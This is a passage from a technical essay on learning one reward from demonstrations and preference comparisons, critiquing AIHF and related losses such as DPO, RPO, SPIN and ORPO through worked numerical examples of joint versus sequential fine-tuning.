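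The maximum-likelihood reward is β log(p/π0) plus a constant, where p is the demonstrators' distribution, π0 is the reference policy, and β is the weight on the KL penalty. Training the reward with a sigmoid loss to prefer demonstrations over sampled responses gives the same reward if β = 1 and the samples come from π0. If β = 0.1 and the samples still come from π0, the reward differences are ten times too large. For example, suppose π0 splits evenly between two responses and demonstrators write the first 60% of the time. The resulting policy then writes it 98% of the time. Dividing the reward difference by β inside the sigmoid corrects the scale.

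Drawing losers from the current policy, as the tutorial prescribes, can make the policy oscillate. Suppose β = 1 and the policy already matches the demonstrators. Then p/q is 1 everywhere, so the refitted reward is flat. The next policy step still has a KL penalty towards π0, so the policy returns to π0. In the following round, the losers come from π0, the reward is log(p/π0), and the policy returns to p. With exact optimisation, this cycle repeats forever. At β = 0.1 the swings are wider. In the 60–40 example, the policy goes from 98% on the first response to almost 100% on the second.

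Small reward steps, with the policy keeping up, prevent the swings. Reward and policy then settle where r = log(p/π_r), up to a constant, and substituting the closed form for π_r gives

$$r(y)=\frac{\beta}{1+\beta}\,\log\frac{p(y)}{\pi_0(y)}+\text{constant}$$

This is the maximum-likelihood reward divided by 1 + β, a reduction of 9% at β = 0.1 and of half at β = 1. For the 60–40 example, the different targets compare as follows:

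| Fit to the demonstrations | Reward gap, β = 1 | Policy, β = 1 | Reward gap, β = 0.1 | Policy, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 0.405 | 60–40 | 0.041 | 60–40 |
| Log-sigmoid, losers from π0 | 0.405 | 60–40 | 0.405 | 98–2 |
| Log-sigmoid, losers from current policy, small steps | 0.203 | 55–45 | 0.037 | 59–41 |

Replacing each score r(y) inside the sigmoid with r(y)/β + log(π0(y)/q(y)) lets training keep using fresh samples and still aim at the maximum-likelihood reward. The best fit is then β log(p/π0), whichever policy generated the losing responses. Computing log π0(y) and log q(y) takes little compute for a response that already exists.

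It is hard to say how much this matters in practice, since real training never gets near an exact optimum. Zeng and colleagues' 2025 experiments ran two rounds at 7 billion parameters and started each policy step from the previous round's policy, which may be why the scores rose instead of swinging up and down. For the AIHF reward model that the tutorial evaluates, Zeng and colleagues took the losing responses from the base model, so its training matches the middle row of the table, with real preference pairs added.

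### What the alternation costs

Li and colleagues concede that joint training may take considerably more computation than training in stages. With PPO, the last stage of the sequential pipeline holds four models in memory: the policy, the frozen reward model, the frozen reference model and a critic, which predicts how much reward a partly written response will earn. The alternation uses the same four but needs more memory because it also trains the reward model.

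By a common rule of thumb, training a model with the AdamW optimiser takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, while a frozen model takes 2. A model with 7 billion parameters therefore takes about 112 gigabytes to train and 14 when frozen. If all four models are this size, ordinary PPO needs about 252 gigabytes before any working memory, and training the reward model too raises this to 350. Li and colleagues had eight processors with 40 gigabytes each, or 320 in total. They could not run AIHF with PPO at this size and used online DPO for the policy step.

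A developer can avoid the extra 98 gigabytes by moving the idle model's optimiser data elsewhere, because the reward and the policy are trained one at a time. Doing without a critic saves more memory. Zeng and colleagues describe a method called RLOO that needs no critic. It samples several responses to a prompt and scores each one by subtracting the average reward of the others from its own. Three responses with rewards 1, 0 and 0 get scores of 1, −0.5 and −0.5.

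The joint update takes additional computation because every demonstration needs a response from the policy, whereas fitting a reward to existing preference pairs requires no new text. One pass over the 208,000 demonstrations in AIHF's larger experiments could require generating up to 106 million tokens at the maximum length of 512 tokens, and these samples become outdated as the policy changes. Li reduces the amount of generation by using each batch of responses for several reward updates before the next policy update. Responses from the policy step can also serve as losers if their prompts come from the demonstration set.

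Repeating the policy step may add the most compute. The sequential pipeline runs reinforcement learning once, against a finished reward. Ten rounds of alternation with a full run in each would take about ten times as much compute. Since each round continues from the previous policy, a developer can instead divide the updates of one run among the rounds, and the additional compute then goes mostly to reward training and generation. In their robot-control experiments, Li and colleagues ran 5,000 steps of reinforcement learning between reward updates. Shorter policy steps take less compute, but they also leave the policy further from the near-optimal one that the convergence proof requires.

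In Li and colleagues' language model experiments, the alternation started from SFT models, so it didn't save the compute used for SFT either. A comparison at equal compute would therefore have to give the sequential pipeline more reinforcement learning, or more rounds of reward training on newly generated responses.

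## Single-loss versions without a separate reward model

Developers can avoid the cost of alternation by writing the reward in terms of the policy, as DPO does. The rearranged closed form, r = β log(π/π0) + β log Z(x), can replace r in both terms of the joint objective. The demonstration log-likelihood collapses:

$$\log\pi_0+\frac{r}{\beta}-\log Z=\log\pi_0+\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_0}+\log Z-\log Z=\log\pi(y\mid x)$$

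So the demonstration term becomes the SFT objective. In the comparison term, β log Z(x) cancels as usual. The joint objective is now

$$\max_{\pi}\ w_1\,\mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{demo}}}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{pref}}}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}\Big)\Big]$$

The second term is DPO's objective. Li and colleagues call the combination Direct AIHF. The formula in their paper divides each response's probability by the other response's reference probability. That must be a misprint, because it reverses the sign of π0's contribution.

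This substitution is exact. Z(x) is no longer an obstacle, because a language model's token probabilities add up to one by construction. In the running example, the policy is (0.731, 0.161, 0.108), β is 1, a demonstrator writes the second response and a rater prefers it to the first. Differentiating the single loss with respect to the policy's three logits (its log-probabilities before rescaling) gives (−1.462, 1.570, −0.108). This equals the reward's gradient in the alternating algorithm, but computing it here requires no sampled response.

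By the earlier rule of thumb, a policy with 7 billion parameters and a frozen reference model need about 126 gigabytes of memory, compared with 350 for the alternation with PPO. Training also requires no generated text.

However, the same value of w1 weights demonstrations differently in the two algorithms. The substitution keeps the factor 1/β that the alternating version omits, so at β = 0.1 demonstrations weigh ten times as much in Direct AIHF. This helps explain why Li and colleagues tried such small weights. At the start of training from π0, the gradient has a factor of β/2 for each preference pair, or 0.05 at β = 0.1, and a factor of w1 for each demonstration. With their smallest weight, 0.0001, a demonstration's factor would be 1/500 of a pair's, which makes Direct AIHF nearly the same as DPO.

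### What dropping the constraint allows

The single loss drops AIHF's constraint that the policy must be optimal for the reward. Zeng and colleagues illustrate the danger with three possible responses and a reference model that gives them probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0). A rater prefers the first to the second. DPO's loss for this pair is

$$\log\Big(1+\Big(\frac{\pi(y_2)}{\pi(y_1)}\Big)^{\beta}\Big)$$

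which reaches its minimum of zero whenever π(y2) is zero and π(y1) is positive. The policy (1, 0, 0) is therefore no better than (0.1, 0, 0.9), which nearly always writes a response that no rater has seen. RLHF cannot end up there, because the optimal policy multiplies π0 by something finite and π0 gives the third response no probability at all.

The example proves less than it seems to, since a real language model gives every response some probability, however small. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, use a version with reference probabilities (0.45, 0.45, 0.1). In that case the optimality constraint excludes nothing. Suppose β = 1 and the raters' choices imply that the first response's reward is 2 higher than the second's. These two rewards both fit:

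| Reward | Optimal policy |
|---|---|
| (1, −1, 0) | (0.82, 0.11, 0.07) |
| (1, −1, 2.63) | (0.44, 0.06, 0.50) |

The policy in the second row is optimal for a reward that assigns an absurd value to the third response. Fitting a reward to preferences alone does not rule out such a reward either.

In practice, RLHF has a reward network that may well give sensible scores to unfamiliar responses, and its policy step samples such responses and scores them. DPO never samples or scores its own policy's responses. Zeng and colleagues cite an experiment on Anthropic's dialogue data in which GPT-4 preferred the PPO model's answer in 42% of comparisons and the DPO model's in 30%, with the rest tied. They conclude that reinforcement learning appears to be necessary, but one such margin and a toy example are limited evidence for that conclusion. Li and colleagues' own single-loss variants came close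 to the full algorithm on benchmarks.

In the tutorial's example, adding a demonstration removes all probability from the third response without any sampling. If the first response is demonstrated, the loss gains the term −w1 log π(y1), and only (1, 0, 0) minimises both terms for any positive w1. Demonstrating the second response would also remove the third, because the comparison term depends only on the ratio of π(y1) to π(y2). Moving probability from the third response to the other two while keeping their ratio makes the demonstration more likely and leaves the comparison term unchanged.

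In Direct AIHF, this protection extends to preference prompts without demonstrations only if the network generalises. Liu and colleagues instead apply the SFT term to the preferred response of every pair, so the protection covers every preference prompt directly. They found that the log-probability of preferred responses fell steadily during DPO training and stayed notably higher when the SFT term was added.

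### When π0 has already seen the demonstrations

The reference model can greatly change how much influence the demonstrations have, even though it appears only in the comparison term.

Recall the case in which writers choose the shorter of two answers 80% of the time and raters prefer the longer one 80% of the time. With equal weights, β = 1 and a uniform π0, the joint fit splits the policy 50–50. Now suppose the developers first ran SFT on these demonstrations, so that π0 already writes the shorter answer 80% of the time, and then train on the same demonstrations again. Write L for the policy's log-odds in favour of the shorter answer. The gradient of the loss vanishes where

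$$\big(0.8-\sigma(L)\big)+\big(0.2-\sigma(L-\log 4)\big)=0$$

which gives L = log 2, or a split of 67–33 towards the writers. The comparison term treats the raters' preference as a departure from π0, and π0 is where the writers already are. The SFT term then pulls the policy back towards the same place. To get 67–33 with a uniform π0, one would have to give the demonstrations 3.5 times the weight of the comparisons. Double counting is, if anything, a mild name for it.

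This also applies to the version with a separate reward, which has the same objective, and so to all of AIHF's larger experiments. One remedy is to split the demonstrations, using one part for SFT and the other for the joint loss. Another is to start training from the SFT model's weights but use the pretrained model as π0, since the exact optimum depends on the reference model but not on the starting weights. But the KL penalty then keeps the policy near a model that hasn't learned to answer requests.

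### The same loss from pessimism

Liu and colleagues arrive at SFT plus DPO without assuming that demonstrators reveal a reward. They start from overoptimisation, in which a policy exploits errors in a reward fitted to limited data. Their remedy is to choose the policy that does best under a deliberately unfavourable reward:

$$\max_\pi\min_r\ \eta\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\,y'\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)\big]\Big)+\ell(r)$$

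Here ℓ(r) is the average negative log-likelihood of the raters' choices, and η sets the degree of pessimism. The minimisation over r lowers the reward of whatever the policy writes as far as possible without fitting the raters' choices much worse. Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so the policy's reward is measured relative to that of a baseline policy, π_base.

Three steps turn this into a single loss. Under some conditions, the maximisation and the minimisation can swap places. For a fixed reward, the maximisation over policies then gives β log Z(x), as before. That leaves −r(x, y′) + β log Z(x) for the baseline's responses, and substituting the policy for the reward turns it into −β log π(y′|x) plus a constant. The loss to minimise is

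$$\eta\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[-\log\pi(y'\mid x)\big]+\text{DPO loss}$$

Liu and colleagues' Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO) is Direct AIHF with w1 = ηβ and the baseline's responses in place of the demonstrations.

They also prove that with N preference pairs, the learned policy's shortfall in true reward, relative to any policy whose responses the data cover well, shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. This coverage condition is useful because the data need not cover bad responses. But the bound contains a factor of (1 + e^R)², where R is the largest possible reward. At R = 5 this factor is about 22,000, and the bound is uninformative until N passes seven million, more than a hundred times the size of UltraFeedback. The swap in the first step also requires something like a convex set of candidate rewards, a condition that linear rewards satisfy but neural networks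 in general do not.

A developer could minimise this loss for the reason given by either derivation, but neither derivation confirms the other. The two reasons lead to different advice about everything the formula does not specify.

The weight on the SFT term is one example. The theorem sets both η and β in proportion to 1/√N, apart from a slowly changing factor. The DPO gradient also contains β, so the SFT gradient shrinks relative to it as 1/√N. With a hundred times as many pairs, the ratio falls about tenfold, because more data reduce the need for pessimism. On the likelihood interpretation, demonstrations are evidence in their own right, so the relative weight should stay the same if both datasets grow a hundredfold.

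The two readings also differ on what counts as a demonstration. For RPO, the baseline can be any policy that the preference data cover, and Liu and colleagues mention the initial model's own responses as an option. The SFT term would then only discourage the policy from abandoning things π0 writes, and those responses would be worthless as evidence of what people want. Their experiments used the preferred responses as the baseline. This is fine for pessimism but awkward for a joint likelihood, because it uses the same judgement twice and treats the better of two bad answers as though someone had chosen it from all possible answers.

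Zeng and colleagues list RPO among the methods that use both demonstrations and preferences. Its formula does use both, but the RPO experiments added no demonstration dataset to the preference pairs, so their success can't show that demonstrations and preferences share a reward. A direct test would be to train Direct AIHF twice, once with real demonstrations and once with samples from π0 instead. If most of the improvement over DPO remained with the π0 samples, regularisation would be the better explanation for it.

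### Self-play versions

Li and colleagues derive a second single loss from the log-sigmoid form of the reward update, in which the demonstration beats a response y′ from the current policy π_t. Substituting the policy for the reward gives

$$\max_\pi\ w_1\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim D_{\text{demo}},\,y'\sim\pi_t}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y'\mid x)}{\pi_0(y'\mid x)}\Big)\Big]+\big(\text{the DPO term}\big)$$

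This method is called Self-Play AIHF. It doesn't need a reward model, but it does need generated text again. In the 7-billion-parameter experiments, the policy generated responses to 50,000 prompts at the start of each epoch, and training then compared these responses with the demonstrations.

Without the DPO term, this is almost SPIN. Zeng and colleagues present SPIN as a game between a scoring function, trained to separate demonstrations from generated responses, and a policy, trained to raise its score while staying close to its previous version. The policy step has a closed-form solution proportional to π_t exp(f/β), where f is the score and π_t is the previous policy. SPIN therefore restricts f to the form β log(π/π_t), which lets a single loss train both. According to the tutorial, the inverse-RL update reduces precisely to SPIN, but its formulas differ in the reference model, which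 is the previous round's policy in SPIN and π0 throughout in the inverse-RL version.

SPIN and Self-Play AIHF's demonstration term coincide in the first round and differ after that. With small steps, the Self-Play AIHF term settles at the compromise worked out earlier, which falls short of the demonstrators' proportions. SPIN has no fixed model constraining it, so it can settle only where the policy matches the demonstrators.

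SPIN may not reach the demonstrators' policy. If each round finds the exact optimum, the policy's distance from the demonstrators in log-odds is multiplied by 1 − 1/β. At β = 1, the policy matches the demonstrators after one round and stays there. At β = 0.1, the factor is −9, so each round leaves the policy nine times as far from the demonstrators, on the opposite side. In the earlier 60–40 example, an even split becomes 98–2 after the first round and almost 0–100 after the second. Real training stops well short of the exact optimum, which reduces the overshooting, but overshooting is one possible reason why SPIN's second round collapsed in the experiment by Zeng and colleagues.

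Ji, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play with Adversarial Critic*, give a self-play method, SPAC, that starts from pessimism like RPO. A critic scores the policy's new responses as low as possible relative to responses in the dataset, while still explaining the raters' choices. The policy then moves towards what the critic scores highly. The same substitution merges the two, with π_t as the reference model:

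$$\min_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_t,\,y'\sim D_{\text{pref}}}\Big[\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_t(y)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y')}{\pi_t(y')}\Big]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{pref}}}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_t(y_w)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_t(y_l)}\Big)\Big]$$

A single round of SPAC with a very large λ is DPO. Ji and colleagues say that SPAC reduces to SPIN when λ = 0. Their convergence theorem requires λ to grow with the square root of the number of pairs, so the self-play term shrinks relative to the preference term at the same rate as RPO's SFT term. Such large values made training numerically unstable, so in practice they applied a log-sigmoid to the self-play term and set λ as low as 1.

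SPAC, which Zeng and colleagues describe as what remains of AIHF after the DPO substitution, resembles AIHF only in form. It has no demonstration dataset, and Zeng and colleagues themselves classify it as a preference-only method in the tutorial's experiments. Ji and colleagues allow y′ to be the preferred response, the rejected one or both, and in their experiments they averaged the log-ratios of the two. The self-play term therefore raises the probability of rejected responses as well as preferred ones, and only the DPO term distinguishes them, so y′ cannot be read as a demonstration.

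### Which related losses assume a shared reward

Several other methods add an SFT term to a preference term, and they can look like joint reward learning whether or not anyone derived them that way. A useful comparison is the loss that follows from applying IIA strictly, with both π0 and 1/β in the comparison likelihood. The substitution then removes every trace of the reference model and the temperature:

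$$\max_\pi\ w_1\,\mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{demo}}}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{pref}}}\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi(y_w\mid x)+\pi(y_l\mid x)}\Big]$$

Contrastive Preference Optimization (CPO), a 2024 method for machine translation, has this form at β = 1, with the preferred responses as demonstrations. CPO replaces DPO's reference model with a uniform one, which saves memory, and adds the SFT term to keep the policy near the preferred translations. It therefore fits a shared-reward model, although its derivation doesn't assume one. Like the strict formula, it uses raw probabilities, which favour short responses.

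ORPO, which Hong, Lee and Thorne proposed in 2024, has no reference model either. Li and colleagues describe it as a way to do SFT and preference training in one session. Its preference term compares the odds p/(1 − p) of the two responses, where p is the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities. Treating log(p/(1 − p)) as the reward makes this term a Bradley-Terry model, but a demonstrator who followed that reward would not produce responses with the probabilities that the SFT term assumes. Because the two terms imply different rewards, ORPO is a practical way to combine SFT and preference training but does not jointly estimate one reward.

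UFT (Unified Fine-Tuning, 2024) trains on demonstrations and on feedback about responses through the same implicit reward, β log(π/π0). However, it scores each demonstration individually instead of computing its probability among all possible responses, so it doesn't use the demonstration likelihood.

| Loss | Responses in the SFT or self-play term | Reference model | Shared reward behind both terms? |
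|---|---|---|---|
| Direct AIHF | Separate demonstrations | Fixed π0 | Yes |
| Self-Play AIHF | Separate demonstrations | Fixed π0 | Yes, with an altered demonstration term |
| RPO | Preferred responses | Fixed π0 | One reward, learned from preferences only |
| SPAC | Preferred and rejected responses | Previous policy | One reward, learned from preferences only |
| CPO | Preferred responses | Uniform | Compatible at β = 1, but not assumed |
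| ORPO | Preferred responses | None | No |
| UFT | Separate demonstrations | Fixed π0 | Yes, without the demonstration likelihood |

*Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (2025) takes the idea of a shared reward furthest, by treating ordinary SFT as a form of reward learning. In its account, SFT is the special case that uses total variation, a measure of the distance between two distributions, and its weakness is the missing KL term. When β log(π/π0) replaces the reward in the max-min form of the demonstration likelihood, the average reward of the policy's own responses, divided by β, equals the KL divergence from π0. This enters with a minus sign and the KL penalty with a plus sign, so the two cancel and nothing keeps SFT close to its starting model. The paper reports that lowering the learning rate improves performance significantly, and that using other divergences, which keep the KL term, brings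 further gains. Both remedies change the SFT stage itself, so they need no preference pairs or joint loss.

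## What the joint and the sequential estimates converge to

Li and colleagues explain why joint training should beat the sequential pipeline by analysing a case simple enough to solve exactly. It has one prompt with a finite set of possible responses, a reward that can take any value for each response, and a reference model that is uniform before any fine-tuning. In their October 2026 tutorial, Zeng and colleagues still cite this analysis to support the claim that joint learning handles unbalanced data better.

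Let p_i be the share of demonstrations that consist of response i. As shown earlier, the SFT policy is then p, and its implicit reward is R_D(i) = β log p_i, up to a constant. Fitting the comparisons alone gives a second reward, R_P. The analysis keeps the factor 1/β in the comparison likelihood, so β eventually cancels.

In the sequential pipeline, reinforcement learning then starts from π0 = p, which gives

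$$\pi_{\text{seq}}(i)\ \propto\ p_i\,e^{R_P(i)/\beta}\ \propto\ e^{(R_D(i)+R_P(i))/\beta}$$

The sequential policy is the optimal policy for the sum of the two rewards. If q is the policy that R_P alone would produce from a uniform reference model, the sequential policy is proportional to p_i q_i.

The joint policy has no such formula in general. Write n_i for the number of demonstrations of response i, w_i for the number of comparisons it won, |D| for the total number of demonstrations and m_ij for the number of comparisons between i and j. Setting the derivative of the count-weighted log-likelihood to zero gives one equation for each response:

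$$n_i+w_i=|D|\,\pi_i+\sum_{j\ne i}m_{ij}\,\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i+\pi_j}$$

The left side counts how often people chose response i, by writing it or by preferring it. The right side is how often the policy predicts they would. The joint estimate is the policy that makes the two sides equal for every response.

Li and colleagues rearrange this equation into a weighted average of p and q and argue that averaging reduces variance. The rearrangement is exact for two responses but not for more, because they treat q as if it solved an equation that contains the joint policy's probabilities.

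With more than two responses, "averaging" only loosely describes the joint estimate. Suppose 1,000 demonstrations split 20–60–20 among three responses. Raters compare the first response with the third a million times and prefer the first in 75% of cases. They compare the second with the third only ten times and split evenly. The comparisons alone imply the policy (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), so both sources give the third response a probability of 0.2. The joint estimate is about (0.3, 0.6, 0.1), because it takes the ratio of the first to the third from the raters and the share of the second from the demonstrations. This result is sensible, but no average of the two policies could give the third response a probability below 0.2.

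### Multiplying odds and averaging frequencies

With two responses, both estimates are easy to compute. The sequential pipeline multiplies the odds from the two sources, and the joint estimate pools the counts:

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{seq}}(1)}{\pi_{\text{seq}}(2)}=\frac{n_1}{n_2}\cdot\frac{w_1}{w_2},\qquad \pi_{\text{joint}}(1)=\frac{n_1+w_1}{|D|+|P|}$$

In Li and colleagues' main example, the two responses are equally good. A hundred demonstrations split 50–50, but ten comparisons happen to split 6–4. The sequential pipeline multiplies the demonstration odds of 1 by the comparison odds of 1.5, which gives the first response a probability of 0.60. The joint estimate gives it 56/110, or about 0.51. Ten labels from evenly divided raters split 6–4 or more unevenly about 75% of the time.

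Swapping the two datasets gives ten demonstrations that split 6–4 and a hundred comparisons that split 50–50. The sequential estimate is still 0.60 and the joint estimate is still 56/110. The sequential pipeline does not account for which source is smaller.

The variance formula makes the same point for repeated samples. If the true probability of the first response is p in both sources, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\pi_{\text{joint}})=\frac{p(1-p)}{|D|+|P|}$$

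Li and colleagues note that this is smaller than the variance from demonstrations alone or from preferences alone. They do not work out the variance of the sequential policy, which is the comparison that matters. At p = 0.5 it is roughly the sum of the two single-source variances. With 100 demonstrations and 10 comparisons, the standard deviations are as follows:

| Estimate | Standard deviation |
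|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 0.050 |
| Comparisons only | 0.158 |
| Sequential | about 0.17 |
| Joint | 0.048 |

The sequential policy is more than three times as noisy as SFT alone, so in this case a developer would do better to skip the preference data. The joint estimate is hardly better than SFT, because ten comparisons add little to a hundred demonstrations, but at least the comparisons don't make it worse. With equal amounts of demonstration and preference data, the gap between the sequential and joint estimates is narrower, but the sequential variance is still about four times the joint variance.

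### When both sources agree

All of these examples have a true split of 50–50, which hides a larger difference between the joint and sequential estimates. Multiplying even odds by even odds gives even odds, so the sequential policy is right on average and its only error is noise. When one response is better, the sequential policy is wrong even on average.

Suppose writers produce the first of two responses 70% of the time and raters prefer it 70% of the time. The joint estimate pools the counts and gives 0.70. The sequential estimate multiplies the odds and gives (7/3)² = 49/9, which is a probability of 0.845. This difference doesn't come from sampling noise, so the sequential estimate would still converge to 0.845 with more data.

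When both sources agree on a distribution p, the joint estimate converges to p and the sequential estimate converges to p², rescaled to sum to 1. The sequential estimate therefore turns a 60–40 split into about 69–31, and a 90–10 split into almost 99–1.

When the sources disagree, the joint estimate moves towards the larger dataset and the sequential one ignores size:

| Demonstrations | Comparisons | Sequential | Joint |
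|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 6–4 | 0.600 | 0.509 |
| 6–4 | 50–50 | 0.600 | 0.509 |
| 700–300 | 700–300 | 0.845 | 0.700 |
| 800–200 | 20–80 | 0.500 | 0.745 |

The joint estimate is not clearly better in the last row. If the thousand demonstrations are independent and the raters resemble the writers, 0.745 is the better summary. If a single model wrote all the demonstrations and the hundred comparisons came from careful people, the pipeline offers useful protection because its estimate does not depend on dataset size. The choice therefore depends on whether both kinds of data reflect the same reward, as the premise states.

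The 0.700 figure also depends on the uniform reference model. In AIHF's larger experiments, π0 had already learned from the demonstrations, so the joint fit counted them twice. If π0 gives the two responses probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30, and the two terms have equal weight at β = 1, the joint fit gives the first response a probability of 0.787. So AIHF as Li and colleagues ran it in those experiments would close only about 40% of the gap between 0.845 and 0.70.

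### Is the sharper policy wrong?

Whether 0.845 is an error depends on what the model is for. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) argues that a model should reproduce the proportions of people's preferences. Its example is a restaurant chain that asks whether to add a vegan or a spicy meat dish. The chain needs to know whether customers split 90–10 or 20–80, and a model that exaggerates majorities would mislead it.

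They show that the KL penalty passes the reference model's bias on to the final policy even if the reward model represents the raters perfectly. Replacing the KL divergence with another f-divergence does not remove the bias. In their example, people prefer apples to oranges 70–30, but the model answers 90–10. At β = 1, this would happen if the reference model preferred apples 79–21. Stopping training early can reduce the distortion, but the objective still has the wrong optimum.

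Their remedy drops the reference model and rewards entropy instead:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]+H(\pi)$$

The solution is proportional to exp(r), so it matches the raters' proportions under the Bradley-Terry model. A bonus for entropy alone would also reward gibberish, so the practical version applies it only among responses that resemble natural language. Xiao and colleagues found that the KL divergence between the trained policy and the distribution implied by the reward model fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B, another small open model. These figures measure how well the policy matches a learned reward, not whether people prefer the results.

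For many requests, matching the proportions of raters' choices is the wrong goal. If 70% of raters pick the correct answer to a factual question and 30% pick the wrong one by mistake, the model should not give the wrong answer 30% of the time. A policy that gives the correct answer with probability 0.845 is better than one that does so with probability 0.70, and 0.99 is better still. The Bradley-Terry formula does not distinguish raters who make mistakes from a minority with different tastes.

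This is a good argument for sharpening but a weak one for the sequential pipeline. The pipeline squares the odds because two stages happen to use the same preference, and a developer who wants a high reward has no reason to stop at the square. A developer can also sharpen the joint estimate deliberately, by fitting the reward to the pooled data and then running the last policy step at half the temperature. When both sources split 70–30, this gives 0.845, the same as the pipeline. In the 50–50 and 6–4 example, it gives 0.518, while the pipeline gives 0.60. Sharpening after pooling strengthens the preference that all the data support, so the chance imbalance in the ten labels has little effect.

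### How far the temperature can correct the sum

The pipeline has a setting of its own for this. In ordinary practice, developers fit the reward without the factor 1/β, so the temperature of the reinforcement learning stage determines how much the comparisons count:

$$\pi_{\text{seq}}(i)\ \propto\ p_i\,q_i^{1/\beta}$$

In the first example, raising β to 10 brings the sequential policy from 0.60 down to 0.510, almost exactly the joint answer. Lowering β to 0.1 gives 0.983. So part of the argument against the pipeline applies only when β is badly chosen.

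However, β changes only the exponent on the comparisons, and the exponent on the demonstrations is always 1. In the mirror example, where the demonstrations are the noisy source, the comparisons split evenly and give no reward difference, so the policy stays at 0.60 whatever β is. When both sources split 70–30, a larger β brings the policy closer to 0.70, but only by ignoring the raters' comparisons.

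Adding an entropy bonus with weight α to the usual objective gives control over both exponents. Maximising the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence plus α times the entropy leads to

$$\pi(i)\ \propto\ p_i^{\,\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}\;q_i^{\,1/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

When α = 1, the exponents sum to one, so combining two sources that agree on a 70–30 split gives 70–30. If β = |D|/|P| too, each source counts in proportion to its size, and the first example and its mirror both give 0.509. Xiao and colleagues' remedy is the case α = 1 and β = 0, which leaves out the demonstrations.

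With two responses, a staged pipeline with two well-chosen settings can nearly reproduce the joint estimate. In the example with conflicting sources, the pipeline gives 0.757 and the joint fit gives 0.745. They differ because the pipeline averages log-odds, while the joint fit averages frequencies. Matching the joint estimate would be much harder on real text, because an exponent below 1 flattens the SFT model's distribution, which moves probability towards the many unlikely strings, most of them gibberish.

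### Demonstrations as a prior

A different reply denies that the pipeline counts anything twice. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the optimal policy as an application of Bayes' rule:

$$\underbrace{\pi_r(y\mid x)}_{\text{posterior}}\ \propto\ \underbrace{\pi_0(y\mid x)}_{\text{prior}}\ \underbrace{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}_{\text{evidence}}$$

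The reference model gives each response a prior probability that ignores its quality, and the reward provides the evidence that updates this prior. On this view, the prior should be multiplied by the evidence, not averaged with it.

The sequential estimate makes sense if the raters are treated as a filter. Suppose a model drafts 100 replies, 70 of the first kind and 30 of the second, and the raters accept 70% of the first kind and 30% of the second. They accept 49 of the first kind and 9 of the second, so the first kind makes up 49/58, or 0.845, of the acceptable drafts. The sequential pipeline gives this share correctly, while the joint estimate of 0.70 is too low.

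Which formula is right depends on whether the writers have already applied the raters' filter. Suppose writers think of the two replies equally often but write down only what they find acceptable, at the same rates of 70% and 30%. The demonstrations will then split 70–30 because of quality, and passing them through the raters' filter applies the same judgement twice. InstructGPT's contractors were trying to write good answers, so their demonstrations must reflect quality to some extent. But the demonstrations also reflect habits of phrasing unrelated to quality, and for those it is reasonable to treat them as a prior. Real demonstrations are a mixture, so neither formula is exactly right.

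Korbak and colleagues meant the prior to be a pretrained model. Applying their argument to an SFT model moves the demonstrations from the evidence into the prior, which Bayes' rule does not require. One could equally start from the pretrained model and update on demonstrations and comparisons together, as AIHF does when π0 has not seen the demonstrations.

The mathematics also can't show that a particular π0 should be the prior. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026), a paper on training agents whose underlying model is closed, proves the same equivalence for whole sequences of states. It presents this as an established result from the literature on control as inference, and the proof holds for any π0 and any reward.

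The Bayesian reading also covers only uncertainty about which response to write, not uncertainty about the reward. Six wins out of ten and 600 out of 1,000 give the same fitted reward and therefore the same update, although the second is much stronger evidence. Treating the demonstrations as a prior therefore doesn't solve the problem from the first example, where ten noisy labels can push the policy to 0.60. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their perspective offers little guidance on settings such as β.

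The paper's most useful contribution here may be that it separates choosing a target distribution from approximating it. The sequential and joint methods have different targets, so better optimisation would bring each closer to a different policy.

### Responses that nobody demonstrated

The third example by Li and colleagues is a simulation with 50 possible responses. They draw 2,000 demonstrations from only the first 45 responses, and 200 comparisons for every pair, including pairs that contain the last five. On average over 100 repetitions, SFT and the sequential pipeline give the last five responses no probability and the others too much, while the joint policy stays close to the true probabilities.

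The pipeline's failure follows from the product formula, because no reward can raise p_i if it is zero. A neural network never assigns a probability of exactly zero, so the problem is milder in practice, but an SFT model can still make a good response very rare.

The success of the joint estimate is weaker evidence for joint learning than it appears. Fifty responses form 1,225 pairs, so the simulation has 245,000 comparisons but only 2,000 demonstrations. The comparisons carry roughly 60 times as much statistical information about differences between the responses' rewards. The joint policy is therefore nearly the same as a policy learned from the preferences alone, and the preferences cover every response.

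The joint estimate's small error comes from the demonstrations. With counts at their expected values, it gives the five missing responses a combined probability of 9.8%, while the true value is about 10%. Preferences alone would get this right on average. With only one comparison per pair, or 1,225 in total, the joint estimate gives the five responses only about 3%. Their absence from the demonstrations lowers their estimated reward, and there are too few comparisons to correct it.

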